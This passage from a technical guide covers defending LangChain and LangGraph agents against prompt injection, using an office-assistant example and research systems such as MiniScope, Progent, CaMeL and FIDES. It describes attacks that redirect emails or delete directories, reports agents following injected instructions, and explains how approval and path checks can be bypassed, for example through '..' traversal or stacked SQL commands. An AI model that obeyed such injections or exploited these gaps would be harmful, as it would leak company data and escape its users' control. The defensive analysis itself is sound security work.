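A tool can also have more access than is apparent from its arguments. According to LangChain, the object that fills the `runtime` parameter includes a list of all available tools. An imported function that declares this parameter could therefore presumably call the others directly, without producing a tool call visible to the model or an approval step. Putting the function in a separate tool node should shorten that list, but hostile code in the same process can look for the other tools elsewhere.

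### Values that the model can't set

LangChain has two ways to give a tool a value that isn't in the model's schema. LangChain's *InjectedState* describes an annotation that fills an argument with either the whole graph state or one named field from it. LangChain's *ToolRuntime* describes the newer `runtime` parameter, which includes a separate object called the context. LangChain now recommends `ToolRuntime` over the older annotation. Some `ToolRuntime` fields seem to need LangGraph 1.1.5 or later.

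A reply tool with the older annotation could start like this:

```python
def reply(body: str, to: Annotated[str, InjectedState("requester")]):
```

The model sees only `body`, but the address is no more trustworthy than the `requester` field in the state. An attacker who can write to the state can redirect the email without giving the model an address.

The context is safer for this purpose. LangChain describes it as static information for one invocation, such as a user ID or a database connection. The application supplies it separately from the state, so a node's ordinary update doesn't change it:

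```python
app.invoke(user_input, config, context=Request(session.email, chosen_reports))
```

`frozen=True` only partly makes the context static. It stops code from assigning a new `requester`, but code can still change an ordinary dictionary inside the object, so the developer should store a read-only copy in `reports`. The context also offers no protection if callers can supply it through the web interface. On LangSmith Agent Server, LangChain's hosted runtime, the `runtime` object includes the authenticated user, which is a better source for the requester's identity than a name in the request.

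| Source of the address | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| visible argument | the model, and anyone whose text influences it |
| field in the graph state | nodes, tools that return a `Command`, callers of `update_state`, possibly clients |
| long-term store | any tool or program that writes to the same entry |
| context | the code that starts the run, or a client if that code copies client data |
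| authenticated user | whoever can log in as that user or alter the server's code |

The store is a particular risk. In one LangChain example, the model chooses both the key and the value that a tool saves, and another tool later reads the value back. If `reply_to_requester` looked up the requester's address in the store, an injected instruction could save a new address in one conversation, and the next email would go to that address.

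#### How securely LangGraph fills the hidden values

Hiding an argument from the schema doesn't by itself stop someone from supplying it. In an older LangChain guide, *How to pass run time values to tools*, the model's schema omits `user_id`, but code that invokes the tool directly passes it as an ordinary argument. A custom node that forwards a call's arguments unchanged might therefore accept a `user_id` from a forged call.

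According to *How to pass runtime to dynamically bind tools?*, a thread in LangChain's forum, `ToolNode` adds the hidden values to the call's arguments just before it invokes the tool. That order suggests, but doesn't prove, that the framework's value would replace one supplied by the model. A developer can test this on the installed version by giving `ToolNode` a handwritten call with an extra `to` argument and checking which address the function receives.

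The same thread describes a custom node that calls a tool directly, which leaves the `runtime` parameter empty. The call fails because the parameter is required, as it should when a security value is missing. A developer who makes the parameter optional to avoid the error could end up with a tool that runs without identifying who made the request.

Missing state fields raise a similar problem. Leone reports in *fix(langchain): handle NotRequired fields in InjectedState without KeyError* that `ToolNode` raises an error when an optional field is absent, and proposes a change that avoids it. That change is convenient when the missing field is a display preference, but if it is the permitted recipient, the tool itself would then have to refuse to send anything.

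### MiniScope and the smallest set of permissions

Handwritten limits can work for an assistant that produces one kind of report, but an assistant that connects to Gmail, Slack and Dropbox may have hundreds of functions, so researchers have built systems that work out the permissions for each task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one application access to their account on another service. Services divide this access into scopes, such as permission to read email. MiniScope takes the list of scopes, and the functions each one allows, from the services' public documentation.

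The system then works as follows:

1. The agent submits a plan of the tool calls it wants to make.
2. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers all of them, where a scope's cost is the number of functions it allows.
3. If the agent lacks any of these scopes, the user can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.
4. A checker compares every later call with the granted scopes. It attaches the user's real credentials only to calls that pass, so the agent never holds them.

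For each scope v, the solver sets a variable xᵥ to 1 if it chooses the scope and 0 if it doesn't. It minimises the sum of cost(v) · xᵥ while ensuring that at least one chosen scope covers each planned call.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than picking scopes for the whole plan. Suppose a plan needs calls p and q. Scope A allows p and two other functions, B allows q and two others, and C allows p, q and two more. The narrowest scopes for the individual calls are A and B, which together allow six functions, but C covers both calls and allows only four.

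Allowing fewer functions isn't always safer. C allows fewer than A and B, but one of its extra functions could delete the mailbox, while the extra functions in A and B do nothing worse than list folders. C therefore has a higher maximum loss. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that the difficulty also arises with real Microsoft permissions. For some tasks, either of two permissions is sufficient, neither includes the other, and Microsoft assigns both the same privilege level. A task may therefore have more than one least-privilege set, and the one the solver returns depends on the cost function.

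#### What MiniScope's tests measured

Zhu and colleagues built their test agent on LangGraph and put the solver in a node between planning and execution. They used ten real services, with 32 to 247 functions each, and had a model generate the requests. For comparison, they gave a model the same plan and documentation and asked it to choose the scopes.

For tasks that spanned several services, the scopes GPT-5 chose allowed 1.12 times as many functions as MiniScope's on average. The ratio was 1.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.19 for Qwen3-30B, an open model. These 2025 models are no longer the best available, but MiniScope's solver finds the least-privilege set of scopes for a given plan without relying on any model.

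For the same kind of task, average time rose from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and to 20.50 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes, excluding the time users spent deciding. Using GPT-5 also added about $0.063 per request.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the solver to connectors in ChatGPT and Claude and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. These scopes allowed changes to emails, although the interface described the connector as read-only.

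Zhu and colleagues define security narrowly, counting a run as secure if every executed call falls within the permissions the user has granted. They don't report an attack success rate. In their example, an email tells the agent to reply and then delete the email, and MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete. The user's refusal stops the deletion but also aborts the run, so the legitimate reply isn't sent.

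MiniScope doesn't protect against an attack that stays within a granted scope. Once the manager has allowed the office assistant to send email, the contractor can change the recipient without triggering a new permission request. `reply_to_requester` blocks this attack because it limits the recipient argument.

### Progent and policies that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits the arguments an agent can pass to a tool. For example, a rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. Progent blocks every call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call takes precedence over one that permits it. A blocked call normally returns an error message, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

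In Progent, a model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before it reads any outside text. It can then propose changes as the task proceeds. A solver, a program that decides questions in formal logic, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If they would not, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, and developers can have a person decide or use a fixed setting.

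The solver checks whether proposed rules are broader than the current ones, which guarantees that the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval. An injected instruction may influence the rules the model proposes, but it can't change the result of this check. The solver can't determine whether a broader rule is justified, and the first set of rules may already be too broad.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. Task success stayed similar on both. When Progent ran as middleware in a LangChain agent, the attack success rate was again around 1%.

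These results are weaker evidence for the guarantee than they seem. In the main tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion, so the solver's result never blocked a change. The low attack rate came from the rules GPT-4o wrote and Progent's enforcement of them. The initial rules alone, without updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. The 1.0% rate is impressive in one way, because automatic approval was meant to represent the worst kind of user, but AgentDojo's fixed attacks weren't written to deceive a policy model. Shi and colleagues report that Progent still helped substantially in an adaptive test that exploited users' mistakes.

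When a person reviewed Progent's initial rules and every expansion of them, the attack rate on AgentDojo fell to 0%, and only 6% of updates needed approval. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate tools, and handwritten rules eliminated these failures. Progent doesn't try to stop attacks that need no forbidden call, such as those that make the agent give a false summary.

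### Newer systems that fix limits in advance

Several systems from 2026 set limits before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which does this for coding agents. A model predicts the permissions that the whole task and its main agent will need, and ordinary code turns the prediction into a ceiling. When the main agent delegates work, it proposes the helper's permissions, but these can't exceed the ceiling. This would help with a handoff like the one in E11 only if no part of the original task needed the protected file.

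ToolFence uses an isolated model to write the tool limits from the user's request. This model receives the controller's own tool schemas, while the agent gets a separate list that may contain third-party descriptions. This keeps poisoned descriptions in the agent's list away from the model that sets the limits, but someone still has to review the controller's list.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes two more systems: AgenTRIM, which filters the available tools at each step, and PAuth, which derives permissions from parts of the user's request. It notes that these parts can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could include requests the user didn't intend. It also argues that, in addition to prevented attacks, researchers should measure wrongly blocked calls, delay and the burden on users. That would make these systems much easier to compare, because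 an agent with no tools would score perfectly if only prevented attacks counted.

### Where narrow permissions become a burden

`reply_to_requester` suits a request for a summary but not "find out why the project is late and tell whoever needs to know", because no one can tell in advance which files matter or who should hear about them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues against fixed permissions because a set large enough for every task gives most tasks more than they need, and a task's needs can change while it runs.

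A developer can often split such a request into two steps. The assistant first searches the manager's project files and drafts a message, and the manager then chooses the recipients. The assistant loses some autonomy, but only at the step where a mistake would be hard to undo. If a task requires the assistant both to read widely and to send immediately, its maximum loss is high, and a better policy language won't lower it.

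Narrow tools can also leave a company with many similar functions, such as `read_report`, `read_invoice` and `read_contract`, each with its own code to maintain and a description that lengthens the model's input. It usually works better to keep one function and have the application set which files it can read for each request, whether that is three files or 10,000.

Having a model write the policy saves work, but a wrong limit can block a legitimate task or permit too much. If the model sees only the user's request, the contractor's text can't influence it. This separation doesn't help when the user is the attacker, because the model then bases the policy on the attacker's request. Developers can reduce this risk with fixed rules that no model can override. Progent supports such rules, and *Agentao* (2026) similarly applies strict safety checks before its ordinary rules.

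#### Users who approve everything

Approval requests work only if somebody reads them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That percentage suggests approval fatigue but can't establish it alone. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of prompts, compared with 100% for a user who never reads them. A better test would measure how many harmful requests users refuse.

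Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests from different kinds of users. MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the user. One simulated user received about a quarter as many prompts as they would have if each function had needed separate approval. The simulation can't show how closely a tired person would read the prompts.

Reducing the number of prompts can make each approval broader. MiniScope, for example, groups Gmail's 79 functions into ten scopes, so one approval can cover many functions. A request for "full access to your Gmail" is also harder to judge than a request to "send this text to this address". The developer of the office assistant can fix the recipient so that no approval is needed, and have the assistant ask the manager only before sending a message to someone new.

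## Checking tool calls outside the model

To ask the manager only about new recipients, the office assistant needs code that examines each call before it runs. The standard loop's `tools_condition` only chooses which node runs next (routing). LangChain lists two possible results, `tools` and `__end__`, so the function can start the tool node or end the run, but it can't refuse a particular call. It also doesn't check the facts that authorization depends on, such as who made the request and whether that person may use the file or address in the arguments.

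### Where to put the check

A developer could write a stricter router that ends the run when it finds a forbidden call, but it would check only the calls that pass through it. A tool can bypass the router by returning a `Command` that selects the tool node directly, and a program can bypass it by passing `ToolNode` a bare list of calls. A router also normally makes one decision for the whole assistant message, so if the message contains a permitted `read_file` call and a forbidden `send_email` call, either both run or neither does.

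A check is harder to avoid the closer it is to the resource:

| Place of the check | How a call could avoid it |
|---|---|
| the edge between the model and the tools | any other route into the tool node |
| a wrapper around each call in the tool node | a second tool node without the wrapper, a node that calls the function itself, or a tool that calls another tool |
| the tool's own code | another function that uses the same password |
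| the mail server or file store | a different account with broader access |

A wrapper is the most practical place for permission rules because one piece of code covers every tool in the node. The tool or the service behind it should also enforce limits that must always hold, such as keeping file access within the project folder.

### One call through a wrapper

LangChain's *wrap_tool_call* documents a middleware method that surrounds each tool run in an agent from `create_agent`. The method receives a request and a function called `handler`. The request holds the call, the tool, the graph state and the `runtime` object, and `handler` runs the tool. If the method never calls `handler`, the tool doesn't run. In a hand-built graph, the developer can pass a similar wrapper to LangChain's `ToolNode`.

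For the original five tools, a check could look like this in LangChain 1.x:

```python
def may_run(who, name, args):
    if name == "read_file":
        return can_read(who, args.get("path"))
    if name == "send_email":
        return args.get("recipient") in contacts(who)
    return name == "summarise_document"

class CheckCalls(AgentMiddleware):
    def wrap_tool_call(self, request, handler):
        call = request.tool_call
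        who = request.runtime.context.requester
        allowed = may_run(who, call["name"], call["args"])
        write_log(who, call, allowed)
        if not allowed:
            return ToolMessage(content="Not permitted.",
                               tool_call_id=call["id"], status="error")
        return handler(request)
```

`can_read`, `contacts` and `write_log` stand for the company's own code. Suppose the contractor's paragraph has led the model to call `send_email` with an outside accountant's address:

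1. The wrapper takes the requester's identity from the context, which the application filled in from the login session. It finds the manager, whatever the messages claim.
2. `may_run` looks for the accountant in the manager's contacts and doesn't find the address.
3. `write_log` saves the requester, the tool, the arguments and the refusal outside the graph state, where a later node can't overwrite them.
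4. The wrapper returns an error message with the call's ID, so the message list stays well formed. The email doesn't go out.

The model may then try another address, but that call goes through the same check. The last line of `may_run` also blocks `encode_text`, `write_report` and any tool added later without a rule.

The order of middleware matters because a wrapper can change a request before passing it on. LangChain makes the first middleware in the list the outermost layer, so the authorization check should come last. In that position, it inspects the arguments the tool will receive and runs again if retry middleware repeats the call. Asynchronous runs use a separate method, `awrap_tool_call`, and developers should test that this method blocks the same calls.

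If the permission database is down, `may_run` raises an exception and the tool doesn't run. If a developer catches that exception and calls `handler` anyway, every tool call is allowed during an outage.

A check outside the model can still apply the wrong rule. GitLab's entry for CVE-2026-55443 describes LangChain path checks that compared only the start of the string, so a neighbouring folder with a similar name passed. The entry reports no evidence of real attacks. Even a correct `can_read` can approve a path that leads somewhere else by the time `read_file` opens it, as in E6, so `read_file` still needs its own check when it opens the file.

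#### Parallel calls

When one message contains several calls, the wrapper handles each separately, so unlike the router, it can run `read_file` and refuse `send_email` from the same message.

Rules that depend on more than one call are harder to enforce. Suppose the assistant may send only one email reply per request, and the model proposes two at once. If both checks read the counter while it is still at zero, both emails go out. To prevent this, a developer can keep the counter in a database or another store that can test and increase it in a single step, or count the calls in the assistant message before any of them starts.

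### Approval by a person

`may_run` returns only yes or no. For cases that need judgement, LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes middleware that pauses chosen tools with an interrupt and passes the proposed call to a person. The person can approve it, edit its arguments, reject it, or respond in place of the tool.

Rejecting a call returns an error to the model, but a response counts as a successful result. If a manager typed "no, don't send this" as a response, the model would receive a tool message that marks the email as done.

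The developer lists the tools that need review in a setting called `interrupt_on`. According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, a tool without an entry runs without review. If someone adds a `delete_file` tool and forgets to list it, nobody reviews its calls. This default is the opposite of the one in `may_run`.

Since LangChain 1.3.3, developers can add a function called `when` to pause only some of a tool's calls for review. LangChain's examples show the syntax, but neither is a safe rule to copy. The first pauses file writes unless the path starts with `/workspace/`. The slash at the end avoids the flaw in GitLab's entry, but `/workspace/../private/payroll.txt` also starts that way and would go through without review. The second skips review for database queries that start with `SELECT`, but some databases accept a second command after the first, and that command would skip review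 too.

#### A shell command stopped by approval

Lazer and colleagues' shell-command experiment, E4, tests an approval step that acts after the model has followed an attacker's instruction. The agent's task was to inspect a directory and summarise its contents. The injected instruction, placed in the request or in a file the agent retrieved, was to run shell commands that would list the directory and then delete it. The LangChain agent followed the injected instruction, but the configured approval step stopped the commands.

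The agents in LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw resisted the instruction, so E4 doesn't test whether an approval step would have stopped the action. For LangChain, the protection didn't depend on the model noticing the attack, which is the main reason to put a check outside the model. E4 doesn't measure the reviewer's judgment, and a person who approves nearly every prompt could have approved the deletion.

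#### Arguments that change after approval

An approval in LangChain can be as short as `{"type": "approve"}`, which doesn't include the arguments the reviewer read. In the default batched mode, LangChain matches decisions to calls by position, so an application that displays the calls in a different order could approve the wrong one. From version 1.4.6, a per-call mode gives each call its own interrupt and matches each decision to its call by ID. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents.

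Neither mode puts the arguments into the approval. The application can tie an approval to specific arguments by saving the requester, the tool's name and the exact arguments when it shows the request. The innermost wrapper then compares this record with the call that is about to run, and requests approval again if anything differs. The record should be valid for one run of the tool and expire after a while. Like the log, it should be stored outside the graph state.

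A reviewer can also change the arguments openly. In per-call mode, an edit can't switch to another tool, but in batched mode the reviewer also supplies the tool's name. The edited call should go through `may_run` too, since permission to review an email doesn't include permission to send the payroll file. The assistant message can still show the original call after an edit. By default, LangChain notes the replacement in the tool's result, but a developer can turn the note off, so the log has to record the arguments the tool actually ran with.

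LangChain's *Interrupts* gives an example of a `send_email` tool that pauses for approval inside its function. The value that resumes the run can replace the recipient, subject and body. A wrapper that checks the recipient before the function starts would see only the original address, so the recipient check for a tool like this has to come after the interrupt.

#### What runs again after the pause

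LangGraph restarts the interrupted node from its beginning. The same guide includes a hand-written tool node that goes through all the calls in one message, one after the other. Suppose the message contains two `send_email` calls:

1. The node pauses at the first email, and the manager approves it.
2. The node restarts, sends the first email and pauses at the second.
3. The manager approves the second. The node restarts again, finds the saved approval for the first email and sends it a second time.
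4. The node then sends the second email.

This follows from LangChain's documented rules for saved answers. The developer can avoid it by running each call separately or by having the mail code refuse a call ID it has already used.

LangGraph matches saved answers to interrupts by their order within the node. If a node has two interrupts but skips the first one after a restart, LangGraph gives the first answer to the second interrupt. It could then treat permission to read `budget.txt` as permission to email it.

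The `when` function also runs again when the agent resumes. Suppose `when` pauses emails to anyone outside the manager's contacts, and the manager rejects an email to the accountant. If a colleague has added the accountant to the contacts in the meantime, `when` no longer triggers a pause. LangChain warns that the tool then runs and the middleware ignores the person's answer, even a rejection. `when` should therefore use only the call's arguments or values saved before the pause.

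### Fixing the plan before the agent reads the data

`may_run` checks a call's requester, tool and arguments. If the accountant is already among the manager's contacts, the contractor's email passes, because the manager is the requester and may write to the accountant. The code can block this email only if it also checks where the idea to send it came from.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to build an agent that follows this rule for at least some attacks:

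| Pattern | How the office assistant would work | What the contractor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks a ready-made action and never reads its result | change only the file that the action works on |
| Plan then execute | the model lists all the calls before the assistant opens the file | change the text that goes into the calls |
| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each file and returns only a yes, a no or a number | make that file's answer wrong |
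| Dual LLM | one model has tools but doesn't read the file, and another reads it without tools | put false text into a stored value |
| Code then execute | the model writes a short program, which then processes the file | put false text into the program's values |
| Context minimisation | code removes the user's prompt once the model has chosen a call | attack through the file, since this pattern guards against hostile prompts |

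The case for the patterns rests on their design, illustrated in ten example applications, rather than on measured attack rates. Plan-then-execute suits the office assistant. The model can plan its calls from the manager's request alone: `read_file` for `status.txt`, then `summarise_document`, then `send_email` to the manager with the body left blank. The plan is complete before the first call reads the contractor's paragraph, so the paragraph can't add a call for `budget.txt`.

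*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) requires the plan to stay unchanged while the agent carries it out. If a LangGraph developer keeps the plan in the graph state, any node can replace it. A safer design stores the plan elsewhere and has the wrapper compare each tool call with it.

#### False values in a correct plan

A fixed plan doesn't protect values that are filled in while it runs. In an example by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. An injection in the calendar can't add an email or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the whole body.

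The damage is worse if the plan takes its recipient from the data. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send the summary to "the accountant named in the report". The plan contains the right three calls in the right order, but the report supplies the contractor's address as the recipient. The company's information then goes to the attacker even though every call matches the plan.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds the same limit in formal models of agents. When the plan is fixed, an injection can only make an answer wrong, but the plan then uses that answer. In one example, a model without tools quotes private notes in a draft reply, which the plan then sends. Separating the two models didn't prevent the leak because the model without tools could read both the notes and the attacker's text.

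CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds a check on the values passed to tools. A privileged model writes a Python program from the user's request, and a quarantined model without tools processes the untrusted text. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies a policy before every tool call. The interpreter can therefore block an email whose recipient came from the contractor's report, even when the plan includes sending an email at that point.

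The same separation can help between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and treats injected content that reaches an agent through tool outputs as untrusted data, so the content can't influence which calls that agent makes. The agents in E11 treated such content as instructions.

### Following a label through the office assistant

Tracking where values came from is part of information-flow control, an older technique from computer security. Each value carries a label, and code combines the labels whenever it combines the values. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use this technique in FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

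Their labels can have two parts. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted. Confidentiality can be the set of people who may read the value. When a value depends on two others, it is trusted only if both of them are, and its readers are the people who may read both:

| Value | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `status.txt` | untrusted | manager, finance head, contractor |
| `budget.txt` | trusted | manager, finance head |
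| a summary of both | untrusted | manager, finance head |

The integrity label is untrusted because the contractor can edit one of the files. The third row leaves out the contractor because only the manager and the finance head are in both sets of readers. Encoding the text in Base64 or paraphrasing it doesn't help the attacker, because the result keeps its source's label.

The developer could then let `send_email` run only if everything in the model's input was trusted when the model chose the call, the recipient's address is trusted, and the recipient is allowed to read the body.

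An ordinary LangGraph loop would fail the first condition as soon as `status.txt` entered the message list. The whole context would become untrusted. This would keep the assistant safe but make it nearly useless, because the code would block every later email, including the summary the manager asked for.

FIDES avoids this by hiding the file's text from the planning model. It stores the text in its own memory under a name such as `report_1` and puts only the name in the message list, so the context stays trusted. The model can ask for a summary of `report_1`, receive another name, and call `send_email` with that name as the body and the manager as the recipient. Just before the call runs, FIDES replaces the name with the summary and checks the labels. The manager is allowed to read the summary, so the email is sent.

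If the address comes from the report, it is labeled untrusted and the policy refuses the call. If the contractor writes that the project is under budget, the policy permits the email, because the manager asked for a summary and is allowed to read it. Labels restrict where text can go and which decisions it can influence, but they don't establish whether the text is true.

#### Tasks that depend on the hidden text

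Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contains. They give "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app" as a task for which the planner has to know the contents. The planner also has to know the contents of the data for "Find out why the project is late and tell whoever needs to know".

For such tasks, FIDES can have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the hidden text in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may then let the planner use the answer, since one word can't contain an instruction to email a file. The contractor can still choose the word, so the developer has to be willing to let the contractor choose which of the two branches the agent follows.

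A yes or no answer can also reveal a secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a case where labels follow the data but not the choice of branch. In the office assistant, suppose a quarantined model reads both files and answers whether the project is late, and the plan emails a client only if the answer is yes. The contractor's text could make the model answer yes only when a particular salary in `budget.txt` is above a given amount. Even if the email contains nothing from `budget.txt`, the client can learn something about the salary from whether it arrives. Preventing this requires labelling the branch as well, which blocks more legitimate work.

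### Security and completed tasks

These systems are less useful the more legitimate tasks they prevent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a comparatively modest loss in completed tasks and ranks CaMeL as much more secure than removing unneeded tools in advance, marking untrusted text in the prompt, or repeating the user's request after the data.

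Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with appropriate policies, stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded against all the planners they tested, including FIDES, so hiding text from the planner wasn't enough to stop them without the check before each call.

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons for longer before answering, the gain was 16%. These gains probably reflect how often the checks block a basic planner whose context has become untrusted. With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner, a rough measure of how much its added complexity hurts performance. Both models are now old, and this loss might be smaller with a better model as the planner.

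AgentDojo's fixed attacks no longer work on new frontier models, so a perfect score would be weak evidence for a defence that relied on the model to resist them. It is stronger evidence for FIDES, because rewording an injection doesn't change its label. An adaptive attacker would have to find a mislabelled file, a policy that permits too much, or a harmful act that the policy allows. FIDES also assumes that the user's messages and the tools' descriptions are trustworthy, so its guarantee doesn't cover a hostile user or a poisoned description.

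A 2026 comparison measures how often labels are wrong in both directions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to follow an untrusted source's influence on an action:

| Scenarios | Number | NeuroTaint flagged | FIDES flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful: the source affects the action through control flow | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| harmless: the source doesn't affect the action | 140 | 1 | 94 |
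| harmless: several sources cover the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |

FIDES missed more than half of the influence that passed through control flow and raised false alarms in about two thirds of the 140 harmless scenarios. In real use, each false alarm would block a call or send the manager another question. NeuroTaint did much better on both measures but flagged every case with overlapping topics. NeuroTaint's own developers ran the comparison. It measured only detection, so it doesn't show how many tasks an agent would have finished.

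Labelling everything the model has read, whether or not it mattered, causes the alarms on harmless scenarios. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) concludes more generally that text can be dangerous through its influence even when its content looks harmless. However, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing methods for measuring that influence add substantial running time and lack principled rules for deciding when a label can safely be relaxed.

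### Text filters and injection detectors

Filters and detectors are much easier to add than labels. A filter searches text for suspicious patterns, and a detector is usually a model that estimates whether a text contains an injection. In LangGraph, a wrapper can run either on a tool's result after `handler` returns it and before it enters the message list. The agent can still plan as freely as usual, and nobody has to label the company's files.

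Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that detectors make attacks harder, because the attacker must deceive both the detector and the agent's model. But they class detectors as heuristics that aren't guaranteed to stop every attack. The contractor can reword a paragraph until it reads like an ordinary note about missing figures, and similar wording worked in E1 and E2.

Results under adaptive attack are mixed. Nasr and colleagues' rewritten attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences they tested, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 failed only one browser scenario when protected by Anthropic's probes and classifier. A detector can therefore remove most of the practical risk in a given test and still fail against an attacker with more time.

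A detector makes sense where a mistake does little harm. If it flags the status report, the assistant can ask the manager before sending anything. `may_run` and any label policy should still apply when the detector finds nothing. If a developer drops those checks because the detector scores well, the security of the company's files depends on a threshold that an attacker can probe.

### Hardening an application before release

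Labels and wrappers act while the agent runs. Shukla, Bellov and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*, instead change the application's source code before anyone deploys it. Their system works in three stages:

1. An analyser parses the code to find agents, tools and memory. For LangGraph, it looks for `StateGraph` and `add_node()`. A language model then labels sensitive data along the paths to outputs such as emails, and the analyser ranks the risks.
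2. A modifier patches the riskiest paths. It can tighten argument schemas, restrict tools to an approved list, clean inputs and rewrite prompts.
3. A validator attacks the patched application and also runs ordinary tasks, to find out whether the patches broke anything.

Shukla and colleagues tested it on five existing applications built with CrewAI and LangGraph, as well as on AgentDojo. The patches eliminated leaks under basic jailbreaks and instruction overrides, and reduced them by 91% under what they call stress-induced manipulation. They report that the applications kept their intended behaviour, but express this as compatibility rather than as a task success rate like the one for FIDES.

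The results apply more directly to LangGraph than those from AgentDojo alone, because the system worked on real graph code. However, we can't tell how much risk remains after a 91% reduction without knowing how many leaks there were before the patches. The validator also generates its own attacks, including basic overrides of the kind that even gpt-4o-mini resisted in E1 and E2. An attacker who studied a patched application might do better than the validator.

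Some of the patches, such as a tighter schema or an approved list, are enforced even if the developer changes models, while a rewritten prompt works only if the model follows it. The 100% and 91% figures combine both kinds.

The analyser can also produce rules for use at run time, for example that untrusted input must not reach an argument whose value is sent outside the company. For the office assistant, this rule would catch an address copied from `status.txt` into `send_email`, provided the developer also tracks where the address came from, because `may_run` receives only the finished string.
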